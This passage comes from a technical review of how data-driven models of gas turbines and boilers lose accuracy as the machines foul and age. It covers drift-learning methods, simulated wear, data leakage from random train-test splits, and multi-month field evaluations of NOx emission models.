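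GE added the long-term memory and the choice of similar records to DOER. Just after a wash, nearly all recent records come from a dirty machine, but the long-term memory may still hold some from an earlier clean period. The algorithm selects records with similar inputs and outputs, and gives the outputs five times as much weight because they reflect the hidden efficiency. For a record of 100 MW at 15 °C from the imaginary turbine, it would select others close to 100 MW at that temperature rather than those at 96 MW.

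The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for power and heat rate combined, measured from 100 records before each change began until the change ended.

| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, never updated | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| One network, updated continuously | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Original DOER ensemble | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GE's modified ensemble | 2.1% | 1.5% |

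Continuously updating a single network roughly halved the error when the change was gradual, but hardly helped when it was sudden. Both ensembles did much better. GE's additions made little difference. They lowered the error by 0.1 percentage points for sudden changes and raised it by 0.2 for gradual ones, while the standard deviation between series was about 1.5 points or more. One reason may be that the long-term memory held no records from a machine as clean as the one after the first simulated wash, which raised the efficiency to 1.1 when the series had started at 1.0.

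The modified ensemble's average error over each whole series after training was 0.8 percent with sudden changes and 0.5 percent with gradual ones. Both figures meet the 1 percent that GE gives as the general expectation in the field. However, the errors around a wash were much larger, and an operator who looked only at the averages would miss them.

### The same ensemble on a real plant

Xu and colleagues also tested the ensemble on five-minute full-load data from a real plant, covering January 2015 to May 2016. The average error was about 0.45 percent for power and 0.26 percent for heat rate. Around water washes, it was 1.1 percent for power and 0.6 percent for heat rate, slightly lower than the original DOER's 1.3 and 0.8 percent.

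In one example, the power error peaked at 6.11 percent just after the wash. The ensemble processed 13 more records, a little over an hour of operation, before the error fell below 1 percent. The heat-rate error peaked at 2.8 percent and fell below 1 percent after four records.

These results show that a wash can make a model in service less accurate, and that frequent measurements allow it to recover quickly. But they don't show how much of the accuracy came from the ensemble, since the comparison around washes includes neither a frozen network nor a single updated one. Xu and colleagues also found occasional large errors, which they attribute to noise and to conditions new to the ensemble. They suggest testing an updated model on a few records before it replaces the one in use.

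### Two models instead of many

*Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2017), the other GE study, replaces the ensemble with two models and is meant to run on devices with little memory. A long-memory model learns from all records since the last reset, while a short-memory model learns from only the latest 20. In stable conditions the long-memory model should be more accurate because it has more data. After a wash, the short-memory model should recover sooner because new records soon make up most of its data.

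For each new record, the algorithm checks whether the long-memory model's error is above 1 percent and the short-memory model does at least as well. It records a 1 if both conditions hold and a 0 otherwise, and keeps the last 20 results. When more than 40 percent of those results are 1s, the algorithm discards the long-memory model and starts again from the short-memory one. Requiring both conditions avoids a reset when both models are wrong and the short-memory one is worse. After a reset, a straight-line model can take over until enough new records have accumulated, because a neural network would fit so few records too closely.

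If the list contains only 0s before a wash, the algorithm needs at least nine bad records to trigger a reset. At one record every five minutes, this takes at least 45 minutes. The new model then starts from 20 records, some of which may still describe the dirty machine.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on 500 simulated series, again with sudden changes in 265 and gradual changes in 235. The mean error was 6.8 percent for a frozen network, 3.2 percent for a continuously updated one, and 0.56 percent for the alternating learners. The team also adapted an older two-model method, paired learners, to predict numbers instead of categories, and its mean error was 0.60 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from using a short-memory model and a reset rule, and GE's refinements added little.

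The 0.56 percent is an average over whole series, so it isn't comparable with the 2.1 percent in the table above. The corresponding average for the ensemble is about 0.65 percent, so the two methods are about equally accurate, although they may not have been tested on the same series. The simpler method is probably the better choice, since it keeps only 20 old records and doesn't need a large group of networks. Its settings also made little difference. On 20 of the series, every combination the team tried gave an average error between 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

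### How realistic the GE tests were

The simulated washes raised efficiency far more than real ones do. Increasing the efficiency multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1 would take a compressor with a normal efficiency of 88 percent from 79 to 97 percent, a gain of 18 percentage points. Botros and colleagues give figures for 15 real washes, of which only four gained more than 1 point and the largest gained 2.2. A real wash can still have a large effect on power, as the 6.11 percent error at the real plant suggests, because washing also restores airflow. But a wash that changed power by only 0.5 percent would normally not trigger a reset in the alternating learners, because the long-memory model's error would stay below 1 percent.

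The simulated wear was also fast. If the records were five minutes apart, as in the real-plant data, each series of 2,000 covered only a week, with up to two washes. Such fast wear exaggerates the errors of a frozen model, but makes gradual wear harder for an updated model to follow than if it were spread over several months.

Another weakness is that compressor efficiency was the only health variable that changed, so each power reading, combined with the inputs, roughly determines the efficiency. In one respect, though, the test was harder than real operation. The inputs came from a real plant, so the airflow reading didn't respond to the simulated wear. Real fouling would lower this reading and give the model some evidence of the change.

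The most important assumption, which Xu and colleagues state, is that the measured output arrives after every prediction. This is reasonable for electric power, which plants meter continuously, but not for a model that has replaced an emissions analyser. The alternating learners need at least nine bad records before they reset, which would take at least nine months with one reference measurement a month.

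Frequent measurements also make the task easier. At steady full load, you could multiply each prediction by the ratio of the last measured power to the last predicted power. For the imaginary turbine, this would remove the whole error after one record. Neither study compares its methods with such a simple correction, so we can't tell how much the more complicated methods add. Both also predict the output only at the settings the plant was already using, but an operator who wants to optimise the plant needs predictions for other settings.

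### Fouling changes more than efficiency

Real fouling lowers airflow and efficiency together. Meher-Homji, Bromley and Stalder (2013), in *Gas Turbine Performance Deterioration and Compressor Washing*, simulated this for a turbine of about 40 MW. They reduced the airflow by 6 percent and the compressor efficiency by 5 percent, in six steps. The turbine's output fell by 5.5 MW, the pressure at the compressor outlet fell by about 0.7 bar, and the temperature there rose by 10.6 °C. The compressor used slightly less power because it handled less air, so the loss of output came from the turbine section, which received less air at a lower pressure.

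The outlet temperature rose here, but it hardly changed in the calculation by Kurz and colleagues described earlier. They reduced airflow slightly more and efficiency less. Lower efficiency heats the air more, while a lower pressure ratio heats it less, so the balance between these effects probably explains most of the difference. A model trained on only one of these combinations of airflow and efficiency losses could be wrong about what the temperature indicates when applied to the other.

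Changes in different parts can also hide one another. *Performance Deterioration Analysis of Aero-Derivative Gas Turbines* (2025) simulates faults in several components and finds that upward drift in the inlet guide vanes offsets the thermal changes that fouling and erosion cause. A model could therefore appear accurate until a technician corrected the vanes.

Suppose a second kind of wear reduces the imaginary turbine's output by 4 MW at 15 °C but by 7 MW at 30 °C. At 15 °C, an updated model can't distinguish it from the fouling in the earlier example, which reduces output by 4 MW at 15 °C and 3.6 MW at 30 °C. The model's predictions could be accurate all winter but wrong on the first hot day. This problem couldn't arise in the GE series because they contained only one kind of wear.

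The straight-line decline is doubtful too. In *A Forward Model for Route- and Season-Dependent High-Pressure Compressor Efficiency Deterioration*, which doesn't set the loss in advance, efficiency falls quickly at first and then levels off as the deposits approach a limit. If industrial turbines behave the same way, a learned model needs updating most often just after a wash.

### Newer simulations with several worn components

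NASA's N-CMAPSS data set is a common source of simulated wear in aircraft engines. According to *CruiseBench* (2026), the data set combines recorded flight profiles with simulated wear and provides the true health values alongside the sensor readings. Some parts of it contain several kinds of wear, but *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) uses a part in which only the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine changes, so that there is a single true value to compare with. The paper also leaves out the early stage of wear and keeps only short flights, with three engines for training and one for testing.

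N-CMAPSS has no maintenance events. PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) includes compressor washes as well as workshop visits for the compressor and the turbine. Contestants had to predict how many flights remained before each event. But the challenge covers only eight engines, and Leyli-Abadi and colleagues criticise its fixed rates of wear.

Their own simulation, described in the previous section, comes closest to testing the GE findings under more realistic wear, because several components wear together and maintenance recovers only part of the loss. The results agree with GE's in one respect: a method that follows gradual wear well, here the Kalman filter, can still have trouble with a sudden repair.

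This may be because Leyli-Abadi and colleagues set up the filter on the assumption that health changes only by small random amounts from one step to the next, typically about 0.03 percentage points. If a component has lost 2 points of efficiency, maintenance that recovers 60 to 80 percent of the loss changes it by 1.2 to 1.6 points at once, about 40 to 50 times as much. GE's reset rule avoids the trade-off between a fast response and low noise because it discards the old model only when there is evidence of a change.

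The agreement is limited because Leyli-Abadi and colleagues estimated the health of each component, while the GE teams predicted power and heat rate. None of these newer studies repeats the GE comparison with several components wearing together, so it is still unknown how much GE's error figures would change.

Even a simulation with many kinds of wear reflects its designers' choices. *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026) simulates fouling and leaks in heat exchangers using random wear models that were chosen because they are easy to adjust. The paper doesn't claim that they are more accurate than existing models.

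The way researchers impose the wear can also limit what a test shows. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of security in industrial control systems, tests an outdated model of a plant by changing the pump efficiency in the model while leaving the simulated plant the same. It concludes that the model needs retraining beyond about 15 percent drift. But the alarm compares sensor readings with fixed pump rates and doesn't use the model, so changing the model can't show whether real pump wear would set off a false alarm.

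Simulated wear can be made more realistic by learning it from real machines. An abstract in ASME Turbo Expo's *Optimization II* session describes a neural network that generates artificial histories of power and compressor efficiency, modelled on several years of data from three gas turbines. The researchers compare the artificial and real histories, then train a prediction model on the artificial ones alone and test it on the real ones. However, three turbines provide little information about how wear differs between sites.

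## Tests on past plant records, and how the choice of test data hides the problem

Unlike simulated data, the records of a working plant contain real wear, mixed with unlabelled repairs, sensor faults and changes in operation. Researchers use these records for replay tests, in which they fit a model to some of the rows and check its predictions on the others. The result depends heavily on which rows they hold back. A chronological split uses test rows that are all later than the training rows, while a random split uses test rows chosen at random from the same period.

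### One turbine in Turkey

Many studies of emissions models use the same public record, which comes from *Predicting CO and NOx emissions from gas turbines* (Kaya, Tüfekci and Uzun, 2019). The record contains hourly averages from a gas turbine in north-western Turkey from 2011 through 2015. *Environmental Pollution Prediction of NOx by Predictive Modelling and Process Analysis* (Rezazadeh, 2021) describes the plant as two 160 MW gas turbines whose exhaust heat makes steam for a third generator.

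The record has 36,733 hourly rows, covering about 84 percent of the hours in those five years. The turbine was presumably shut down or running below 75 percent load, the lowest load in the record, during the remaining hours. Each row has nine inputs: the temperature, pressure and humidity of the outside air, the pressure drop across the air filter, the pressure at the compressor outlet, the gas temperatures before and after the turbine section, the exhaust pressure, and the energy produced. The outputs are carbon monoxide and NOx. NOx averages 65 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas (mg/m³) and ranges from 26 to 120.

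The record's official page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Turbine CO and NOx Emission Data Set* (2019), lists a year for each row but no date, and no variable for washes, repairs or analyser calibrations. Rezazadeh points out that fuel consumption and compressor outlet temperature are also missing. The formula for compressor efficiency given earlier needs that temperature, so the record provides no direct way to track fouling.

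Kaya and colleagues proposed fitting and tuning models on data from 2011 to 2013, then testing them on 2014 and 2015. The official page asks users to follow this chronological split. Kaya and colleagues applied it to groups of 50 extreme learning machines, the type of network that GE used in its simulations. They first left out each of the first three years in turn and predicted it from the other two. The best settings gave a mean absolute error of 4.57 mg/m³ for NOx. The same settings gave an error of 10.37 mg/m³ on 2014 and 2015, more than twice as large.

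Their other score fell only from 0.67 to 0.61. They call it R-squared but calculate it as the squared correlation, which a constant offset in the predictions doesn't change. NOx in the whole record has a standard deviation of about 11.7 mg/m³, and a squared correlation of 0.61 leaves 39 percent of the variance unexplained. The best straight-line correction of the predictions would therefore leave a root mean square error of roughly 11.7 × √0.39, or 7 mg/m³, and a smaller mean absolute error. The actual mean absolute error was 10.37 mg/m³, so the predictions must have been offset or wrongly scaled.

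Kaya and colleagues reduced the error to 7.27 mg/m³ by dropping two inputs, humidity and exhaust pressure. They then tried several ways of combining the 50 networks, training on 2011 and 2012 and using 2013 to choose between settings. The main result they report from this round is 7.91 mg/m³, but the combination that produced it wasn't among the best two on the 2013 data. The two with the lowest errors on 2013, 4.74 and 5.41 mg/m³, had errors of 11.29 and 10.77 on the test years, so someone choosing a model at the end of 2013 would have ended up with an error of about 11.

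### A network that failed in 2015

Zheng and Rezazadeh (2022), in *Application of Neural Network in the Prediction of NOx Emissions*, fitted a small neural network to the same record twice. For the first fit, they trained it on 2011 to 2013, validated it on 2014 and tested it on 2015. For the second, they mixed the rows, taking 60 percent of each year for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

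| Rows | R-squared | Root mean square error (mg/m³) | Mean absolute error (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split by year** | | | |
| Training, 2011–2013 | 0.72 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Validation, 2014 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Test, 2015 | 0.05 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| **All years mixed** | | | |
| Training | 0.82 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Validation | 0.81 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Test | 0.82 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

An R-squared of 0.05 means that the network's predictions for 2015 were barely better than guessing that year's average every time. This comparison is slightly harsh, since nobody knew the 2015 average in advance. But the root mean square error, which doesn't depend on that comparison, also nearly doubled between the training years and 2015.

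The root mean square error for 2015 (10.8 mg/m³) is close to the mean absolute error (9.6 mg/m³), so most of the errors were of similar size. If a few very bad hours had caused the high root mean square error, the mean absolute error would be much lower. The spread in the size of the errors is √(10.8² − 9.6²), or about 5 mg/m³. If nearly all the errors had the same sign, the 2015 predictions were off by a shared 9 or 10 mg/m³, with a scatter of about 5 mg/m³, which is also the total error of the network trained on mixed rows. In that case, the network still followed the ups and downs of NOx in 2015 but consistently predicted too high or too low.

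This is an inference, because Zheng and Rezazadeh don't report the average signed error. Predictions that were 10 too high all winter and 10 too low all summer would give the same two figures. A plot of the 2015 residuals in time order would show which explanation is right, but the paper plots residuals only for the mixed-row network.

### Ageing or something else

Zheng and Rezazadeh attribute the poor result to "severe degradation of the gas turbine system", but they didn't test this explanation against others. A recalibrated NOx analyser, retuned burners or a change in the gas supply could also have shifted the relation between the inputs and NOx, and nothing in the record rules these out.

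It is hard to tell from the yearly figures whether the error came from slow wear or a single change. Slow wear would make the error grow from 2014 to 2015, but a single change halfway through 2014 would also give a moderate error for that year and a larger one for the next.

Rezazadeh was more cautious in his earlier paper, writing that he would need more detailed data to find the cause of the change. But he did show that something other than NOx had changed. For each year, he fitted a straight line relating compressor outlet pressure to exhaust pressure. At the average exhaust pressure, the line gives an outlet pressure of 12.18 bar for 2011 and 11.95 bar for 2015. The line's R-squared was between 0.98 and 0.99 in each of the first four years, then fell to 0.88 in 2015.

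So a shift in the NOx analyser can't fully explain what happened to this plant, because the analyser doesn't affect either pressure. But the pressures aren't clear evidence that the turbine aged. Dirt in the boiler that the exhaust passes through could raise the exhaust pressure without any change in the turbine. A pressure sensor could also be faulty. The greater scatter in 2015 may mean that the relation changed during the year, so that one line no longer fits the whole year's data.

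This may also be why Kaya and colleagues got better predictions for 2014 and 2015 when they dropped exhaust pressure. A model that has learned to rely on the old relation between two pressures will predict less accurately when that relation changes. But they dropped humidity at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered.

### What a random split measures

Zheng and Rezazadeh sensibly concluded that the training data should include recent records. They then adopted the network trained on mixed rows, and even used it to recommend operating settings. Its R-squared of 0.82 measures how well it fills in missing hours within the period its training data covers. That is useful if the analyser fails for an afternoon and the plant needs to estimate the missing readings later. The score is weak evidence of the network's accuracy in 2016, for two reasons.

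A random split puts neighbouring hours in both the training and test sets. With 60 percent of the rows used for training, a test hour has an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.4²) of being next to at least one training hour. Weather, load and dirt change little in an hour, so a flexible model can score well by finding the most similar training row and repeating its NOx value.

A random split also puts the same health states in both the training and test data. Suppose the imaginary turbine from the earlier sections produces 100 MW at 15 °C in its first year, 96 MW in its second and 92 MW in its third. A model trained on randomly selected rows from the first two years has examples of both 100 and 96 MW. If some input reveals which year a row comes from, the model can predict both correctly, and a test on the remaining rows from those years will show almost no error. But the training data has no examples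 of the 92 MW the turbine produces at 15 °C in its third year.

In Zheng and Rezazadeh's case, the second reason probably matters much more. Their network has only ten units in two layers, or about 86 adjustable numbers for 22,040 training rows, so it can't memorise individual hours. Its errors on training and test rows are also nearly equal. The improvement from 0.05 to 0.82 must therefore come mainly from training on the conditions of 2015. The year was not an input, but the altered relation between the two pressures could have indicated it.

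Computer scientists call this problem data leakage. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, define it as forbidden information accidentally getting into the training data and distorting the evaluation. They cite a survey that found more than 290 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. They stress that whether something counts as leakage depends on the task. A model that fills in a missing afternoon of data can legitimately use the hours before and after it, but a model that predicts next year's emissions can't use next year's measurements, because they don't exist yet when the prediction is made.

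Leakage can also happen before the split. If a researcher uses the whole record to set the limits for removing outliers, scale the inputs or select the best ones, the test years influence the model even if the later split is chronological.

### A ship's fuel use under both splits

How much difference the split makes also depends on the model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two kinds of split on records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. The records held about 3.9 million readings of steady cruising, taken once per second, from August 2024 to June 2025. The models predicted fuel use from the ship's speed, the depth of its hull in the water, the wind and the waves. Each model learned from 80 percent of the readings in the comparison and was tested on the other 20 percent, which were either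 selected at random or the latest in the period.

| Model | R-squared, random | R-squared, chronological | Root mean square error, random (litres per hour) | Root mean square error, chronological (litres per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (the average of many decision trees) | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |

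Anyone who relied on the random split would have chosen the random forest, which was the worst of the three models on later readings. Repeating the random split wouldn't have revealed the problem, because every random split had the same flaw. When Chittamuru and colleagues repeated it ten times, the root mean square error of each model varied by less than 0.08 litres per hour.

These results concern the choice of test data and are very little help in understanding wear, because the ship had received new engines before the records began and eleven months is a short time for engines to wear. Chittamuru and colleagues give two other reasons why the tree-based models failed. Such models can't predict values outside the range in their training data. The models tested also relied heavily on the depth of the hull, which varied in the training records but stayed constant during the final test period.

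On the ship, the linear model did slightly better on the later readings, so the basic relation between speed and fuel use seems to have held. The random split hid the fact that the flexible models had memorised local conditions. In the Turkish record, a network too small to memorise anything failed in 2015, which suggests that the relation itself changed. Neighbouring rows should also have less effect in hourly records than in readings one second apart.

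### Random splits in recent papers

Researchers still publish scores from random splits of the Turkish record. Sinap (2025), in *Outliers Treatment for Improved Prediction of CO and NOx Emissions*, trained on a random 80 percent of the rows and tested on the other 20 percent. Sinap also used tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the rows serves once as the test set for a model fitted to the rest. The abstract gives a best R-squared of 0.92 for NOx and a root mean square error of 2.8 mg/m³. The results section gives a higher R-squared, 0.997, for a different way of treating outliers. Sinap calls the method reliable, but neither score comes from a test on a later year. The scores therefore can't be compared with Zheng and Rezazadeh's 0.05 for 2015, and they don't show that better algorithms have solved the problem.

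Sinap's survey of earlier work includes NOx scores as low as 0.47 and 0.60 for other models of this record, but it doesn't include how each team chose its test rows. The low scores may be due to harder tests rather than worse models.

*Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) uses only the 7,152 rows from 2013, with fivefold cross-validation. It compares ways of choosing inputs, so testing on a later year matters less. But the inputs that work best within 2013 may not remain useful in 2015, as Kaya and colleagues' experience with exhaust pressure suggests.

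The same uncertainty affects work on other plants. In *Application of Machine Learning Models for Carbon Monoxide and Nitrogen Oxides Emission*, Zeinalipour, Barriere and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on 113,675 full-load records from August 2019 to April 2021. They don't explain how they chose the test rows. The best model for NOx was a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the four most similar training records. It had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.8 percent, against 8.1 percent for linear regression.

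That many records in 21 months is an average of seven or more per hour. If the split was random, the four most similar records would often come from the same hour as the test record, and the model would be copying a measurement taken minutes earlier. Such leakage would explain the model's success, but the nearest-neighbour method can also work well on tests without leakage. A chronological test would show whether the model would keep its ranking.

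Yousif, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Model for Accurate Prediction of Gas Emissions*, used 39,672 hourly records from an Iraqi plant, covering 2015 to 2019. For each model, they chose the split between training, validation and test data that gave the lowest error. The split was 50/40/10 for their standard network and 60/20/20 for their improved one. Both results look better than they should because the researchers tuned the test along with the model. The two models were also tested on different amounts of data.

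### A test in time order

A sound replay test fits a model to the records available on some date, then uses it on later records, as a plant would. Kaya and colleagues' procedure already has the essential feature, a block of later years kept out of training. Several additions would make it more informative.

The researchers should leave a gap between the training and test blocks, because otherwise the first test hours are nearly identical to the last training hours. As Chittamuru and colleagues note, a chronological split confines this problem to the boundary, so it hardly affects a test block of a whole year. With blocks of a week or two, it could matter a lot. A gap of a few weeks would be enough to separate the weather and load in the two blocks. If the model would go into service three months after data collection ends, the gap should be three months.

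How the data are split matters for tuning as well as for the final test. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost in three ways, all of which kept neighbouring readings together in blocks, and tested the three versions on the same final period. The version tuned on blocks that always came after its training data reached an R-squared of 0.69. The version tuned on blocks from anywhere in the record, with training data from both before and after, scored about zero. The third, tuned separately within three stretches of the record, scored 0.33.

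A single split date also makes it impossible to separate the effect of time since training from that of the calendar year. In Zheng and Rezazadeh's test, 2015 was both the second year after training and the year the two pressures stopped following their old relation. Researchers could separate the two effects without new data by moving the training period forward. For the Turkish record, they could train models on 2011–2012, 2012–2013 and 2013–2014, and test each on all the years that follow. If the model trained on 2013–2014 also fails in 2015, then something changed in or shortly before that year, and slow ageing since 2011 is a poor explanation. If it does well, gradual change becomes more likely.

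If the records are dated, the test can be repeated with the start date moved by a month or a quarter each time. Five years of data, with one year for training, one year for testing and a new start every quarter, give 13 tests. These overlap, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent tests would, but they show whether the error after six months is typical or depends on the season in which training ended. The GE ensemble's test on a real plant moved forward one record at a time, with the model predicting each record before learning from it.

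The results should be in physical units and should include the average signed error, which would have shown whether the 2015 error was an offset. R-squared is a poor choice for short blocks. When Chittamuru and colleagues validated their models within short stretches of the voyage record, ridge regression had an average R-squared of −12 in one set of tests because fuel use hardly varied within each stretch. A simple comparison model also helps. In the final test on the ship, a formula with three coefficients, based on the cube of the speed and the depth of the hull, beat every tuned tree-based model that had the same speed measurement.

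Finally, the researchers should break down the error by time since training and by time since maintenance. Suppose engineers fit a model to the imaginary turbine just after an overhaul and never update it. Fouling costs 1 MW a month at 15 °C, and a wash every four months recovers all but 0.5 MW of the loss since the previous one. The model's predictions are then too high by these amounts:

| Period | At the start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Average |
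|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the overhaul | 0 MW | 1 MW | 2 MW | 3 MW | 1.5 MW |
| After the first wash | 0.5 MW | 1.5 MW | 2.5 MW | 3.5 MW | 2.0 MW |
| After the second wash | 1 MW | 2 MW | 3 MW | 4 MW | 2.5 MW |

The average over the year is 2 MW, which doesn't describe the machine just before or just after a wash. The figures change across each row because of fouling and down each column because of lasting wear. An engineer with only the yearly average might refit the model when an earlier wash would have removed most of the error.

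Nobody can make such a table from the Turkish record, because it has no maintenance dates. A plant that publishes its records could make one possible by including the dates of washes, overhauls, burner adjustments and analyser calibrations.

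## Models watched for months or years after training

Researchers can also fit a model, leave it in place, and compare its predictions with new measurements as they arrive. All the test data then comes from after the training period, and it includes the sensor faults and unusual operating conditions that researchers often remove from a finished data set. Few such studies exist because they take years and need an analyser that keeps running alongside the model.

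### Six models over 28 months

In *Long-term Evaluation of Machine Learning Based Methods for Air Emission Monitoring*, Si, Wiens and Du (2025) followed six models of NOx emissions for 28 months. Si's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Data-driven approach for emission monitoring and management* (2023), lists the algorithms. Three are ordinary, lasso and ridge linear regression. Lasso and ridge penalise large coefficients so that the model follows less of the noise. The others are gradient boosting, a neural network and adaptive boosting. Like gradient boosting, adaptive boosting combines many small models, but it trains each new one mainly on the records that the earlier ones predicted badly.

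Gradient boosting and the neural network had the lowest root mean square errors in training, 0.23 and 0.26 kilograms of NOx per hour, but the highest during the 28 months, 0.51 and 0.57. Adaptive boosting had the lowest error over those months, 0.48.

The models' ranking changed, but their later errors were mostly close. The three linear models must have had errors between 0.48 and 0.51 kilograms per hour, because adaptive boosting did best and the other two models did worst. So five of the six models were within 0.03 of each other, and only the neural network was clearly worse.

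The rise in gradient boosting's error from 0.23 to 0.51 also probably overstates how much the model deteriorated over time, because a flexible model nearly always does better on its own training records than on new ones, even new ones from the same week. If its error had been 0.45 on records held back from the training period, later changes would have added only 0.06. If that error had been 0.25, later changes would account for nearly all of the increase.

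An average over 28 months also hides when the errors occurred. A steady error of 0.48 gives the same overall figure as an error of 0.30 for 20 months followed by 0.76 for the last eight. A month-by-month plot would be more informative than the ranking.

Si, Wiens and Du report contradictory results for the official audits, which compare a model with stack measurements. They write in their abstract that adaptive boosting passed two of the three audits, and then that all six models failed all three. Perhaps adaptive boosting met the accuracy limit twice but failed an accompanying statistical test each time, since they also criticise some of those tests. This is only a guess, and the two statements don't support any pass rate.

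Two of the same researchers, Si and Du, had trained an earlier gradient-boosting model of an Alberta boiler, published in 2020, on 202,047 records with five inputs. It passed all the precision tests in the US specification on held-back records, with a root mean square error of 0.14. The later error of 0.51 can't be read as a decline in that model, because the two studies may concern different equipment. But the difference does show that passing tests on held-back records does little to guarantee that the same method will stay accurate in long service.

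### Whether the 28 months show wear

Si, Wiens and Du give three technical reasons for the poor predictions: the complex models overfitted, some input sensors drifted, and some inputs moved into ranges that were uncommon in the training data. None of these is machine wear. An overfitted model is already overfitted when it enters service. A drifting sensor gives the model false readings from a machine that may not have changed, and an uncommon input takes the model towards or beyond the edge of its operating envelope.

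Wear may still have contributed, since it can push inputs such as fuel flow into unusual ranges or change the emissions while leaving the inputs almost unchanged.

To isolate wear, the researchers would have to keep the models unchanged and remove the other causes one at a time. They could use calibration records to correct the sensor inputs and check the analyser. They could then keep only the hours in which the inputs, alone and in combination, were common during training, and see whether the remaining error grew between repairs and shrank after them. The abstract reports no such analysis. The study is good evidence that models can lose accuracy in service, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from wear.

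### Two boilers in Helsinki

*Indirect NOx Emission Monitoring in Natural Gas Fired Boilers*, by Korpela, Kumpulainen and colleagues (2017), does report a same-day test, which helps to separate overfitting from later change. They studied two 43 MW gas-fired hot-water boilers at a backup heating plant. They measured NOx with a portable analyser and paired the readings with the plant's own data every 15 seconds. They held each boiler at several power levels and varied the oxygen left in the flue gas, then trained four models on data from these periods.

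The four models each had two inputs, fuel flow and flue-gas oxygen. One was a linear formula and another a small neural network. The third was support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve while ignoring small errors. The fourth was a fuzzy system, which blends several linear formulas that each cover part of the input range. Korpela and colleagues first tested the models on the changes between power levels during the same day, then on a separate test run, made on an adjacent day for boiler A and seven months later for boiler B. The table gives the root mean square errors in mg/m³.

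| Model | A, training | A, same day | A, adjacent day | B, training | B, same day | B, 7 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.03 | 2.65 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.70 | 3.80 |
| Neural network | 1.71 | 2.90 | 2.21 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 5.08 |
| Support vector regression | 1.71 | 3.57 | 2.25 | 0.86 | 2.22 | 5.10 |
| Fuzzy system | 1.70 | 3.42 | 3.89 | 0.85 | 7.72 | 9.30 |

On boiler A, the first three models were about equally accurate in the separate run. On boiler B, the neural network fitted the training records much better than the linear model but did worse seven months later. More than a third of the increase in its error appeared on the first day, before the boiler had time to wear. The fuzzy system also failed that day, so its later error is weak evidence of ageing.

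In the later run, seven months on, all the models had similar offsets, which Korpela and colleagues put at about 3 mg/m³. Removing a constant offset of 3 mg/m³ from the linear model's error leaves √(3.80² − 3²), or 2.3 mg/m³, about the same as in training. If the neural network had the same offset, removing it would leave about 4.1 mg/m³. The linear model apparently needed only a new constant, while the network had other errors as well.

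Korpela and colleagues didn't find the cause of the offset, but ordinary drift in the oxygen sensor could explain nearly all of it. They estimate that the oxygen reading could be off by 0.3 percentage points between calibrations. The linear formula for boiler B adds 9.1 mg/m³ of NOx for each percentage point of oxygen, so an error of that size would shift the prediction by 2.7 mg/m³. Wear seems less likely, because the plant runs for relatively few hours a year and the team reports no changes to the process between the runs.

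Heat demand and temperatures in the district heating network also fluctuated so much during the later run that Korpela and colleagues describe the conditions as close to extreme. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the seven months that had passed from that of a harder day's operation. They conclude that the linear models suit long-term use, with relative errors below 3 percent in every test. That is a generous conclusion from one later test on one boiler, and they leave long-term verification to future work.

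The two boilers also confirm that a model fitted to one machine may not work on its neighbour. They were identical except for slightly different air feeds in their burners. At 2.2 percent oxygen and about 25 MW of fuel, boiler A's linear formula gives 118 mg/m³ and boiler B's gives 145 mg/m³. Using the wrong boiler's formula would cause a much larger error than the passage of seven months did.

### Other long records

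The records from working plants are longer, but most are less useful because they contain few error figures. In their 2019 review, Si and colleagues mention the early turbine model that ran beside a certified analyser for more than ten years. They give no error for it, so we don't know whether its predictions were as accurate in the last year as in the first.

The review gives a figure for a Swedish passenger ferry, where Cooper and Andreasson ran a physical model of NOx emissions alongside an analyser for a year in 1997 and 1998. The model's relative accuracy, the error score that regulators use, was 6.7 percent. That is a respectable result for a year at sea, but a single score for the whole period can't show whether the error was growing, and one year is short compared with the life of an engine.

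A third record in the review concerns a gas turbine that Vanderhaegen and colleagues followed for more than a year. They compared a neural network's predictions of NOx and carbon monoxide with an analyser's measurements, and retrained the network at intervals. Retraining every ten days worked best. The predictions stayed accurate through large variations in NOx, but at that interval the network never had to predict more than about ten days past its last retraining. Because the network had regular access to an analyser, the result is almost no evidence of how accurate a network would be after a year without retraining.

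Potts and colleagues report that Bainier and colleagues found a physical emissions model for gas turbines stayed accurate over two years. The Bainier paper's title, *Two years of improvement and experience in PEMS for gas turbines*, suggests that the team worked on the system during that time. Bainier and colleagues also noted that maintaining the system requires training, though it isn't clear from the summary whether this means training the model or the staff.

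Other engineers have put ageing into the model itself. According to Potts and colleagues, Rudolf and colleagues combined validation measurements with long-term operating data to allow for engine ageing in a NOx model. Lipperheide and colleagues did something similar and predicted NOx accurately between 60 and 100 percent power. Potts and colleagues don't report the error of the same model on the same records with the ageing term switched off, which one would need to measure how much ageing mattered for emissions.

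### Whether simpler models last longer

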